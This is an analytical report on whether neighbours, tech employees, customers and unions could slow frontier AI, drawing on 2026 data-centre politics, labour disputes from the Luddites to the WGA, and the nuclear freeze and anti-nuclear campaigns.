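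*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) draws on an August survey of 1,000 American adults. Opponents of data centres preferred the local Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%, and the link remained after the researchers accounted for partisanship, ideology and demographic characteristics. However, voters often adopt the views of a candidate they already like, so some may have turned against data centres because Democrats were campaigning against them.

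Comparing places with and without data-centre projects would be a better test, but the results conflict. Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) reports a Humans First finding that Republican-leaning counties with projects swung away from the party. McLaren cites a Daily Yonder analysis that found a mixed effect in rural counties. Democrats gained almost everywhere in 2026, so a swing in counties with projects proves little unless it was larger than in similar counties without them. Keith Durkin, who directs a public policy institute at Ohio Northern University, told FOX 2 Detroit that it was difficult to draw "a direct causal line" from data centres to defeats.

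Politicians may change course anyway, because they act on what they believe made a colleague lose. In an internal memo before the vote, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee warned that if Husted lost and data centres got the blame, politicians across the country would "not go near the next one". OpenAI also reacted, promising two days after the election to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure for its data centres.

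### Employees: from Project Maven to the unions

Employees can embarrass their company from the inside and can be expensive to replace. Google's staff had both advantages in 2018, when they learned that it was helping the Pentagon to analyse drone footage under Project Maven. More than 4,000 of them signed an open letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to end the work. In an interview with Smith, the tech-worker organiser JS Tan says that the letter's exposure in the New York Times forced Google to agree not to renew the contract. Google could do this without breaking any agreement. The Pentagon carried on with Maven using other contractors.

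The campaign against Project Nimbus went much worse. Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government under this $1.2 billion contract, signed in 2021. Employees protested for years, and in 2024 some occupied Google offices, but the contract continued. Clarissa Redwine, who wrote a book with Tan on tech workers' resistance, told Smith that after one action over Palestine, Google fired everyone involved, including bystanders.

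The size of the deal is one reason for the difference. Giving up Nimbus would have cost Google far more money than giving up Maven, and might have made other governments doubt it as a supplier. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 challenges to AI systems or the organisations behind them, found that institutions' own calculations of cost and benefit help determine the outcome, along with visibility, coalition strength and whether anyone can enforce a concession.

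Tan argues that executives at first sympathised with their activist employees but later got fed up with being told how to run their businesses. After interest rates rose, they cut jobs to restore profits, which left the remaining staff with less leverage. In *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026), Columbia University researcher Emily Mazo says that tech workers feel much more precarious than they did five or ten years ago. Bansal puts the number who have lost their jobs since 2025 at close to 400,000. An open letter is a weaker threat when its signatories fear dismissal than when they can easily get another job.

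Many organisers have therefore turned to unions, and two campaigns in 2026 illustrate what unions may do about AI. In May, DeepMind's UK employees voted to unionise to try to stop the company from providing AI for military use. The same month, Meta's employees began a petition against a programme that records their computer use, including keystrokes and mouse movements, to train AI models. More than 1,600 people signed. Meta made a small concession, saying it would let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time.

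A union usually needs the support of a majority of the workforce to win recognition. Redwine says this requirement led American tech organisers to drop political issues such as military contracts in favour of pay and conditions, which unite more people. DeepMind's employees are an exception so far. A union that must keep a majority at a frontier AI company would find it hard to campaign for a pause, because many members' jobs and shares depend on the next model.

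A single employee can have a large effect by resigning publicly, even if the employer isn't persuaded. According to the Formosa Deportiva feature, PauseAI was gaining about 100 volunteers a week before Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and 681 signed up in the week of the warning.

### Customers: the QuitGPT boycott

The best-known boycott of an AI product, QuitGPT, began in early 2026. Its organisers asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, delete the app and switch to an alternative. They originally complained that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given millions of dollars to a political fund supporting Donald Trump, and that American immigration authorities were using a recruitment tool built on one of OpenAI's models. These complaints had little to do with the dangers of advanced AI. The boycott grew sharply at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon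 just after Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The app-tracking firm Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of ChatGPT on 28 February were 295% higher than the day before. OpenAI then revised the agreement to state limits on domestic surveillance. The boycott may have contributed, but OpenAI's own employees and journalists were also criticising the company. A one-day jump in uninstalls is weak evidence of lasting losses, and the organisers' count of more than 1.5 million participants included people who had only signed up or shared messages. ChatGPT had roughly 900 million weekly users at the time, so even if every participant had left for good, OpenAI would have lost fewer than one user in 500.

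Shell could meet its boycotters' demand in 1995 at a modest cost. Boycotters of frontier AI would be asking OpenAI to give up its main business. They would also have to boycott every company in the race, because a customer who moves from ChatGPT to Claude still pays for the training of more powerful models. Because customers can easily switch chatbots, a boycott of one company is easy to join but nearly useless for bringing about a pause. Businesses would find it harder to switch, since they buy AI under contracts and build it into their software.

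### Would a win slow frontier AI?

| | Neighbours | Employees | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People needed** | A few hundred to force a vote in a small city, then a majority of its voters | Thousands for an open letter, or a majority of the workforce for a union | Probably millions, for a company as large as OpenAI |
| **Target** | A building on a known site | A contract or a workplace policy | One company's product |
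| **Likely result of a win** | The developer looks for another site | Another contractor may take the work | Revenue moves to a rival |

Of the three groups, neighbours need the fewest people and have the clearest results. Refusing data centres could slow frontier AI if developers ran short of sites with enough power, and the delays Denning describes suggest that some already have. But a developer turned away by one town can try another, so state-wide moratoria matter more than local bans. Developers can also build abroad, though days after the midterms Trump threatened to penalise American companies that did so, according to the survey researchers in Talking Points Memo.

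A shortage of data centres might not reduce training first, because a company that fears losing the race could limit its customers' use of its models before it cut back its research. Still, a shortage would have one advantage over a conditional pause, since it would hold back every company building in the United States without requiring them to trust one another, but it would not hold back Chinese developers.

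Most neighbours are not trying to slow AI. When the same researchers asked people why they opposed data centres, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. If companies pay for their own power, use less water and build farther from homes, much of this opposition could fade while training continues, and campaigners for a pause would lose allies. OpenAI promised some of these changes after the election.

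Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that "AI" covers so many different technologies that protests against it often have no clear object, and that laws meant to govern all of it will fail. Their criticism applies less to a pause, which has a narrower target, but voters can see a data centre being built, while few ever see a model being trained.

The employees who train frontier models could affect the work most directly. Tan says that this small group of engineers each have a lot of leverage because companies compete to hire them. If enough of them refused to work on the next model, their company would have to delay it or hire replacements from its rivals, which would slow the rivals too. So far, though, the largest employee campaigns have been about military contracts, workplace surveillance and job security, and Tan says that organisers are only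 beginning to work out how to approach these engineers.

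## What happened when workers resisted new machines?

Most workers who faced new machines had much less leverage than the engineers who train AI models, because the machines could do their jobs. In England two centuries ago, some workers broke the machines, and the government sent soldiers to stop them. American dockworkers and screenwriters later won money, job guarantees or rules on how employers could use the technology by striking or threatening to strike.

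### The Luddites, 1811 to 1816

The Luddites were English textile workers who destroyed machinery in organised raids, often at night. They came from several trades and had different complaints. They took their name from Ned Ludd, a mythical leader who they said lived in Sherwood Forest.

Framework knitters in Nottinghamshire, Leicestershire and Derbyshire had long made stockings and lace on hand-operated frames in cottages and small workshops. They objected to hosiers, the merchants who ordered and sold their work, paying less than the customary price and using extra-wide frames to make cheap, inferior goods. The croppers of Yorkshire, highly skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy shears, objected more directly to technology because new cropping machines were putting them out of work. Weavers in Lancashire opposed steam-powered looms for a similar reason.

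The knitters announced in advance which frames they would break. Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts* reprints their declaration of 1 January 1812, issued from "Ned Lud's Office, Sherwood Forest". They threatened to break frames that made "spurious articles" and frames whose owners ignored the agreed prices or did not pay in coin. A hosier who sold proper goods and paid the full rate was supposed to be safe.

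A February 1812 letter from the Nottingham magistrate Robert Baker, included in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, broadly confirms this account. Baker wrote that in many places a fifth of the frame workers had been out of work before the trouble began. Some hosiers took advantage by offering work at reduced rates, then undersold those who still paid the old rate. Corn was also scarce. Baker thought resentment of the underpaying hosiers was the main motive, and noted that the frame-breakers seldom touched other property. Cloth that one of them took during a raid at Clifton was returned the next day.

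The raiders did not always follow their own rules. In January 1812 armed men broke five frames in George Ball's workshop near Nottingham, although Ball's workmen declared that they had been paid the full rate. The declaration appeared on a reward poster partly funded by the hosier who owned one of the frames, so the workmen may have felt they had to sign it. Pay rates mattered less in Yorkshire. In March at least 30 men with blackened or disguised faces entered a cloth-dresser's house at Linthwaite, broke ten pairs of shears and a brushing machine, and threatened to blow up the premises if they found machinery there again.

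The historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called this kind of raid "collective bargaining by riot". The knitters worked in scattered villages and had no strike fund, so an employer could easily replace strikers, but nobody could work on a broken frame. Hobsbawm cites the town clerk of Nottingham, who explained in 1814 why the knitters were using an ordinary strike against one firm, J. and George Ray. Most of that firm's men owned their frames and could simply stop working. Most other firms controlled their knitters by renting frames to them, and the clerk thought that destroying the frames was probably the most effective way to put pressure on those firms.

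Legal methods had also failed. Parliament had banned trade unions and collective bargaining in 1799, according to Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, and in 1808 it rejected a bill to guarantee weavers a minimum wage. After that defeat, the weavers and townspeople of Royton, near Manchester, issued a handbill that blamed the war with Napoleon for their poverty and urged others to keep their protests lawful. By 1812, many textile workers no longer looked to Parliament for help.

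The government deployed about 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington took to Portugal in 1808, though most belonged to part-time militia and yeomanry units. The Frame Breaking Act of March 1812 made machine-breaking punishable by death. In January 1813 prosecutors at York brought more than 60 men to trial, many of whom had no connection with the Luddites. The courts acquitted 30, and the authorities executed 17 men that year, including three for murdering the mill owner William Horsfall. The authorities made few arrests for a movement whose largest raids involved as many as 100 men. Hobsbawm reports that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite, although many small masters must have known who had broken their frames.

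Raids continued until 1816 but didn't save the hand trades, and by the middle of the century the woollen industry had moved away from hand production. Hobsbawm thinks historians have been too quick to conclude from this that machine-breaking never worked. Wiltshire shearmen, who did the same job as the Yorkshire croppers, attacked mills in 1802 and delayed the spread of the machines there by several years. According to a petition of complaint from 1816, Trowbridge had none of the machines during the war, but their number was now rising daily.

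### The Swing riots of 1830

The next major wave of machine-breaking was in the countryside. Threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks, provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and a water-powered one about tenfold. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began destroying the machines, and the unrest grew to more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, including arson, looting and attacks on officials. The riots are named after "Captain Swing", who, like Ned Ludd, was fictitious.

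Bad weather, a poor harvest, strained poor relief and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed, so it is hard to tell how much the machines mattered. Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to measure this in *Rage against the Machines*. Nobody had kept a register of threshing machines, so they searched 60 regional newspapers published between 1800 and July 1830 and found 549 advertisements, mostly for farms with a machine or from manufacturers naming their customers. They added machines described in agricultural surveys of the period, then matched them to riot records for 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with at least one.

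That comparison could understate the machines' effect on rioting if farmers avoided buying them where they expected trouble, or overstate it if some other feature of a parish, such as how its farms were run, encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore needed something that affected rioting only by influencing where farmers bought machines, and they chose soil. Wheat was the only grain worth threshing by machine, and farmers avoided planting it on Britain's heavy clay, which was wet and hard to work. Parishes on clay therefore had fewer machines, for reasons unrelated to how discontented their labourers were.

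They then compared two differences. After allowing for population, occupations and distance from the first riot, they found that a parish lying entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than one with no heavy soil, and 0.218 fewer riots. If soil affected rioting only through the machines, dividing the second figure by the first gives the effect of one machine:

0.218 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 6.4 extra riots

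This estimate is far higher than the 0.35 to 0.39 extra riots per machine in a simple comparison of parishes. It probably overstates the effect of each machine, because the records omit most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements mentioned a machine in only 36 of them. If the records included about one machine in nine everywhere, the estimate would fall to about 0.7 riots per actual machine, still more than twice the average of 0.3 riots per parish.

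The method also fails if wheat-growing parishes were more rebellious for some reason unrelated to machines. But Caprettini and Voth found that soil did not predict unrest before 1830, when machines were rarer. Parishes on heavy and light soil also had similar population densities, occupations and spending on poor relief.

In the half of parishes farther from a manufacturing centre, each machine was associated with about three times as many extra riots as in the nearer half, probably because labourers near towns could leave for factory work. The link between machines and riots was also stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which poor families used to graze animals. The soil method was too imprecise to use on half the parishes at a time, so both findings rest on simple comparisons, and Caprettini and Voth call them suggestive.

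The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Yet the labourers did more to hold back machines than the Luddites had. Hobsbawm writes that the labourers soon lost the wage rises they had won, but that threshing machines did not return on anything like the old scale. The discussion-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reports that in areas hit by the riots, farmers were slower to adopt new technology, and inventors to take out patents, for decades afterwards.

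Many farmers were half-hearted about the machines. Early models were expensive and unreliable, and a magistrates' clerk in Wiltshire reported that farmers were leaving theirs out in the open for the crowds to destroy. Some magistrates even recommended giving the machines up, until the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, reminded them that machines were entitled to the same legal protection as other property. Hobsbawm doubts that anyone can tell how much of the result was due to the labourers and how much to the employers' reluctance. AI companies are much keener on their product than those farmers were on their machines.

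### The dockworkers' bargain of 1960

Dockworkers on the American West Coast could put pressure on employers without breaking anything. They organised the International Longshore and Warehouse Union after a long and bloody strike in 1934, according to *Longshoremen in 1960 found a way to defend themselves* (2017), an account by IBEW 1245, a union of utility workers. Over the years they won rules on how much cargo a sling could carry, how many men made up a gang and how often cargo had to be handled. These rules protected jobs partly by slowing the work.

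In October 1960 the union and the employers' association agreed to remove those rules from their contracts, under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960). Employers gained the right to change methods of work and to "utilize labor-saving devices", according to the text reproduced in ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* (1960). In return the union obtained guaranteed employment for its existing workforce and large increases in wages and benefits, according to Labor Arts, a labour history project. Employers also paid into a fund for the workers, which had accumulated $13 million by 1966, according to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*.

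The bargain was good for men already on the docks but did little for anyone who might have hoped to work there later. Workers' Liberty, a socialist group critical of the union's leaders, reports that members' support fell from two to one for the first agreement to seven to five for its successor in 1966. The second agreement raised bonuses but let employers choose their own permanent employees. In 1971 a third agreement led to a 134-day strike, which the dockworkers lost. By then the union had given up many of the working rules it might have traded.

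By the early 1960s, fear of automation had spread well beyond the docks. Americans were recovering from a recession, and many thought machines would keep unemployment high. This led to a presidential commission, whose recommendations included income guarantees, help with relocation, education subsidies and government jobs, according to *Will the AI backlash spill into the streets?* by Weinberg, the head of the search company DuckDuckGo. Unemployment then returned to normal fairly quickly, and the worry faded. Weinberg contrasts this quick recovery with the hardship of the Luddites, which lasted for years. Politicians in the 1960s could respond to the fear with a study because job losses never reached the scale people expected.

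### Hollywood writers and East Coast docks

In its 2023 negotiations, the Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, initially demanded that people write all scripts and outlines and that studios not give writers AI-generated source material to adapt. The studios rejected both demands and offered annual meetings to discuss the technology, according to The National Law Review's *Automating Entertainment* (2023). The writers then went on strike for nearly five months, and 99% of those who voted approved the contract that ended the strike, Louisville Public Media (2023) reported.

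The contract made AI scripts less useful for cutting writers' pay, without banning AI. Otherwise, a studio might generate a rough screenplay with a chatbot and pay a writer the lower fee for a rewrite. Under the 2023 terms, described in Writers Guild of America West's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the chatbot's text does not count as assigned material, so the studio must treat the writer as the first author and pay accordingly. Studios must also disclose any AI-generated material they give writers, and cannot require writers to use AI. The terms do not oblige studios to order any particular number of scripts, and the Guild says that work in the industry has since shrunk.

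The writers settled their next contract in 2026 without a strike and won much less on AI. According to Writers Guild of America West's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* (2026), studios must now notify the Guild if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system. The Guild can then ask to discuss payment, but the studios have not promised to pay anything. Members had other priorities, chiefly a health fund that was running short of money. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* (2026) also describes the industry as worn down by the strikes of 2023. The actors' union won a stronger clause the same year, according to *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026), a guide for employers by the employment law firm Jackson Lewis. Producers must bargain with the union if they want to use an AI-generated performer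 in a role that a human would otherwise play.

On the East Coast, the International Longshoremen's Association started from a harder position than either Hollywood union. It had declared that it would accept no automation or semi-automation in any port operation, according to The Maritime Executive, a shipping publication. In October 2024 its 45,000 dockworkers struck for three days, suspending the strike once employers offered a 62% pay rise over six years. The two sides did not settle the automation dispute until January 2025. Their deal let ports bring in more new technology if they hired workers alongside it, and ruled out full automation, Fortune (2025) reported, citing a source close to the talks. Nearly 99% of voting members approved the contract, which runs until September 2030. The World Socialist Web Site (2025), a left-wing critic of the union, objects that semi-automated equipment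 can still spread under joint committees of managers and union officials.

### Threatened strikes over AI in 2026

City employees in California won limits on AI in 2026 by threatening to strike. Russell (2026) reported in *Major Oakland union votes to authorize strike amid contentious contract talks* that more than 94% of voting members of a union of Oakland's professional and technical staff authorised a strike in October. According to the Greek business site Newmoney, they wanted a guarantee that the city would not dismiss or discipline anyone because of AI, advance notice of new systems, and the right to bargain over them. The city agreed to retrain or redeploy people whose jobs were at risk from automation, and the union did not go ahead with the strike planned for 5 November.

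Pay was also at stake, so the vote does not show how many would have struck over AI alone. The three-year deal included rises of 2.5%, 2.5% and 4%, according to Yassin (2026, *In the Details, Week Ending Wrap Up, 11/1/2026*). In San José, too, unions representing more than half of the city's nearly 8,000 employees authorised a strike in August and then reached a tentative deal. The Chinese-language newspaper World Journal reported that the deal gave them a one-off payment and barred the city from relying on AI software alone to decide whom to hire, fire, promote or discipline.

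Yale University's dispute was still unresolved that October, when its unions held their largest rally since 1983, according to Connecticut Public's *Yale workers demand fair contract, and reins on AI* (2026). They accused Yale of introducing a $150 million AI tool without the 90 days' notice its agreement required, and warned it to prepare for a strike. One of the unions, Local 34, has nearly 4,000 clerical and technical members. Deminne reported in *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs* (2026) that the union says AI is shrinking the workforce through "passive automation" without mass layoffs. Ground staff and customer service workers at Alaska Airlines have also picketed for AI protections, on their own time and without stopping work, according to HeadTopics' *Alaska Airlines Workers Picket Over AI and Wage Concerns*.

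### What separated defeat from settlement

| Dispute | Union to bargain for them | Means of stopping work | Demand on technology | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework knitters, 1811–16 | Banned since 1799 | Breaking frames | Customary prices and proper goods | Troops and executions; no lasting protection |
| Farm labourers, 1830 | None | Breaking machines | No threshing machines | 252 death sentences; fewer machines for decades |
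| West Coast docks, 1960 | Strong | Closing ports | A share of the gains | Job guarantees for existing workers |
| Hollywood writers, 2023 | Strong | Withholding scripts | Only people may write scripts | AI allowed, with rules protecting pay and credit |
| East Coast docks, 2024–25 | Strong | Closing ports | No automation | Full automation barred; other machines allowed with new hiring |
| Oakland city staff, 2026 | Strong | Stopping city services | No dismissals because of AI | Retraining or redeployment |

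The right to organise made the clearest difference. The knitters' demands were fairly moderate. They wanted better prices and better goods, which their employers could have provided without giving up their frames. But a hosier who agreed could still be undersold by one who refused, and the knitters had no lawful way to make a contract that bound the whole trade. The dockworkers' employers negotiated through a single association, so a port that accepted the new terms did not risk losing business to a cheaper one on the same coast.

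A union also needs something its employers cannot do without. A few thousand dockworkers can control a *bottleneck*, a point through which a lot of business must pass. They can hold up cargo that the rest of the economy depends on, and ships cannot easily wait. Screenwriters had less control because studios could keep using finished scripts for a while. This helps explain why the writers took almost five months to get a contract, while the East Coast dockworkers got their pay rise in three days.

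Asking for a share of the gains made agreement easier, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient. The East Coast dockworkers demanded no automation at all and still won a ban on the most extreme kind, while the knitters asked for much less and lost. It also helps if there are gains to share. West Coast ports were booming in the early 1960s, partly because of the Vietnam War, whereas the Luddites rose up during a war that disrupted trade and made bread expensive. We cannot tell from six disputes which of these conditions mattered most, especially since the successful unions tended to have all of them at once.

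### Does this fit AI?

Few of the workers whose jobs AI threatens could disrupt much other work by striking. A clerk at Yale, a call-centre agent and a junior programmer work for different employers under different contracts, and many belong to no union. If one firm's clerks strike, its customers can go elsewhere. AI also makes strikes less effective. The studios needed human writers in 2023 because chatbots could not yet replace them, but an employer whose AI system already does much of the work can keep operating with fewer people. Unions therefore have a strong reason to bargain before the technology is good enough to replace their members, as the writers did.

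Passive automation, in which employers leave vacancies unfilled, makes this timing difficult because nobody receives a dismissal notice that might bring colleagues out on strike. Hobsbawm saw something similar in the nineteenth century. Employers tended to bring in machines during good times, when displaced workers could find other jobs, and by the time a slump arrived the machines already had their own operators. Weinberg makes a related point that recent strikes by Hollywood unions, car workers and dockworkers were too far apart in time to become a single movement.

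The Swing riots suggest that anger depends on how quickly jobs disappear and whether people can find others. Caprettini and Voth stress that threshing machines removed the main winter income of a whole region at once, whereas later technologies displaced smaller groups, such as telephone operators, more gradually. AI could resemble those later technologies if its effects are slow and spread across the country. But because it affects many office jobs at once, it could also leave displaced workers without the alternative jobs that labourers near factory towns had in 1830. Voth told the American Economic Association that governments need welfare systems that keep people from losing too much as technology makes society richer.

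American unions are also divided over AI. Liz Shuler, who leads the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, describes its members as "anti-greed" and not anti-technology (Hsu, 2026, *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*). In a federation survey of 1,200 workers, 95% wanted people to make decisions about hiring, firing and pay. National Nurses United has persuaded some hospitals to negotiate over AI software but has not stopped hospitals from using it.

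Apart from the engineers who train the models, the electricians and pipe fitters who build data centres come closest to controlling a bottleneck in AI. If they refused the work, companies would struggle to expand. But these workers are among the industry's strongest supporters. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers has asked its 900,000 members to urge elected officials to oppose any moratorium on data centres, because the construction boom gives them years of work.

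The dockworkers' example is also a poor fit for campaigners who want a pause, because unions bargain over how an employer uses a machine. A good settlement makes workers more willing to accept the machine. Oakland's staff can win retraining, and writers can win payment for scripts used to train AI, while AI companies go on building more powerful models. That may be a good result for someone worried about losing a job, but it does not address the fear that superintelligence could escape human control.

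## What did the movements against nuclear weapons and nuclear power win?

Campaigners who want a technology stopped have closer precedents in the movements against nuclear weapons and nuclear power, which both feared a catastrophe and asked governments for a halt. The two movements shared many members, but opponents of the weapons had to persuade rival powers to hold back together, while opponents of nuclear power could fight each reactor where a company planned to build it.

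### The test ban, 1954 to 1963

The early campaign against nuclear weapons grew out of fear of fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion releases. In March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one died that September. More than 30 million Japanese people signed petitions against the bomb. In the United States, scientists in St Louis collected children's baby teeth and found strontium-90, a radioactive by-product of the tests that the body absorbs much as it does calcium. In November 1961 an estimated 50,000 women in about 60 American cities left their homes and jobs for a day to demand an end to the arms race.

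In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to check for them. American negotiators wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, but the Soviet side would accept only three. A ban on atmospheric tests needed no inspectors, since scientists in other countries could detect the fallout.

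The campaign had made fallout a political problem, but the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 also frightened both leaders into wanting an agreement. The treaty ended most fallout but not the arms race. The United States carried out roughly twice as many tests after 1963 as before, almost all of them underground. Much of the public lost interest once the most visible danger was gone.

### How a simple demand became a mass movement

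The Nuclear Freeze campaign began with Randall Forsberg, a young American defence researcher. In 1979 several peace groups were asking the United States to unilaterally stop making and deploying nuclear weapons. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree if they asked both superpowers to stop. Her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, published in April 1980, proposed an "immediate, mutual freeze" on testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons (quoted in *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement*). She told Time that the demand "had to be simple, effective and bilateral" to get people involved (*Thinking About The Unthinkable*).

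A freeze by both sides was easier to defend than a unilateral one because it would preserve the rough balance between the two arsenals. People could also understand it without knowing the differences between missiles. But it would have left every existing warhead in place, and *Randy Forsberg and the Quest for Peace on Earth* (Smith, 2018) notes that the proposal had critics inside the movement.

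Forsberg and a colleague planned to win over peace groups, then large organisations such as churches and unions, then the wider public, before entering electoral politics. But local enthusiasts put the freeze on the ballot in western Massachusetts in November 1980, to the leaders' dismay, and won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted. Time reports that the proposal had attracted little attention until then. The organisers also tried to look respectable, turning down office space offered by peace groups on the East Coast and setting up their headquarters in St Louis, in the middle of the country.

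Support then grew quickly. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the freeze. On 12 June, nearly a million people rallied in New York, the largest political demonstration the country had seen. That autumn, freeze measures passed in nine of the ten states and all but three of the cities and counties that voted on them. About a third of the American electorate could vote on one. In 1983 polls, an average of 72% supported the freeze and 20% opposed it. The campaign was also endorsed by 25 national unions, although American labour had been fairly hawkish during the Cold War.

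### What Congress did with the freeze

Politicians weakened the demand when it reached Congress. Forsberg had asked for an immediate freeze, but the resolution that Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced in March 1982 asked the superpowers to decide "when and how" to achieve one. In August the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by a margin of two votes and backed an alternative that Reagan supported.

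The House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149, after weeks of debate and many amendments. One amendment would have ended the freeze if the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on reductions within a set period, so members could vote for the resolution while believing that the arms race might soon resume. Later that month the House also approved money for the MX, a new long-range nuclear missile, and some members who had just voted for the freeze voted for the money. The Senate, where Republicans had a majority, rejected the freeze in October.

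The Democrats included the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won 59% of the vote and 49 states. If support for the freeze was still close to the 72% of 1983, many millions of people must have backed both the freeze and a president who opposed it. They liked the proposal, but it did not matter enough to them to decide their vote. Press coverage had already dropped sharply after 1983, and the national campaign shrank. Some of the organisation survived. An interviewee told WGBH, a public broadcaster in Boston, that a 1986 directory listed 5,000 local peace groups. In 1987 the freeze campaign merged with an older group to form Peace Action, which was still the country's largest grassroots disarmament organisation about 30 years after the campaign began, according to Wittner.

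Forsberg's demand suited petitions and town meetings, where people could only accept or reject it. Legislators could support the principle while changing the timetable, adding conditions and still paying for new missiles. This suggests that a campaign needs to decide in advance which parts of its demand it will not trade away, since its allies in a legislature will have to trade something.

### The European missile protests of 1983

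In Western Europe, campaigners wanted to stop particular weapons. In December 1979 NATO, the Western military alliance, decided to place 572 American medium-range nuclear missiles in Europe to counter new Soviet ones. It also offered to negotiate limits on both. The plan set off enormous protests. Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, a textbook chapter, notes that women were especially prominent among the leaders of the disarmament campaign, and a women's peace camp at Greenham Common in England became its best-known site.

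The protests peaked in October 1983, when several hundred thousand people demonstrated in West Germany on a single day and about half a million in The Hague a week later. But earlier that year, voters in Britain and West Germany had elected governments that supported the missiles. The West German parliament approved their deployment in November, the first ones arrived, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks. One of the largest protest movements in postwar Europe had failed to get what it asked for.

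Four years later, in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles of this type. The marchers got the missiles removed in the end, but their opponents can also claim credit for the treaty.

### Did protest move Reagan?

Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, argues that the movement influenced Reagan. Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors negotiated. In April 1982, shortly after the proposal for a nuclear freeze reached Congress, he began saying publicly that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. George Shultz, his secretary of state, recalled that in the autumn of 1983 Reagan suggested that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose abolishing nuclear weapons.

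Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that officials had feared the freeze campaign could weaken support in Congress for new weapons and threaten Reagan's re-election. McFarlane ran a group of officials from several departments who toured the country speaking against the freeze. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped start the campaign, but an FBI report did not support the charge.

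Protest in Europe put pressure on Washington through allied governments. Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* reports that West European leaders pressed the new Reagan administration in early 1981 to resume talks on the medium-range missiles, and that Reagan's advisers were sharply divided over whether to agree. That November Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which neither side would have such missiles. In a talk at the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, Wittner attributed this proposal and the decision not to deploy the neutron bomb in Europe to public opposition. A former government historian and a retired arms negotiator agreed with his broad argument but disagreed with him on important points.

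Some of Reagan's allies thought the protesters were winning. Terry Dolan, who led a conservative campaign committee, complained that "the 'peace' movement has co-opted the administration". In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner considers this an exaggeration.

People who credit hard bargaining point out that the Soviet Union refused the zero option until NATO had missiles to give up. If the protesters had stopped the deployment in 1983, Moscow would have had less reason to destroy its own missiles. Some American officials had supported the zero option because they expected Moscow to refuse it. On this view, the INF Treaty came from Western firmness and from Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985 with an economy that could not easily support an arms race. Reagan may also have had his own reasons for changing course. He had long disliked relying on mutual destruction, and he wrote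 in his diary that *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that he watched in October 1983, left him greatly depressed.

Reagan's public language changed almost three years before Gorbachev took office, so Soviet reform cannot explain the change, but pressure from voters and allies can. The treaties came only after 1985, when the freeze campaign had faded. Protest probably made Reagan readier to negotiate, but he needed a Soviet leader who was willing to make a deal. Wittner argues that the movement influenced Gorbachev too, since he met Western campaigners often and credited antiwar groups with shaping his thinking. But Gorbachev was trying to win over Western opinion and had good reason to give them credit, so his testimony is weaker evidence than McFarlane's admission that the White House was worried.

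A history of the freeze published by Macmillan takes a position in between, crediting the campaign's supporters with forcing policymakers into a "subtler, less frontal approach" to the Cold War. That is a smaller victory than the one Wittner describes, but the evidence for it is stronger.

### From Wyhl to Three Mile Island

Opponents of nuclear power won their first famous victory at Wyhl, a village in the south-west of West Germany. In February 1975 a few hundred people occupied the site of a planned reactor. Police removed them, but days later several thousand people occupied it again. French activists from across the Rhine, whose movement was then stronger than the German one, took part. The occupation lasted most of the year, until the state government, the contractor and the protesters agreed to suspend the project, and the reactor was never built.

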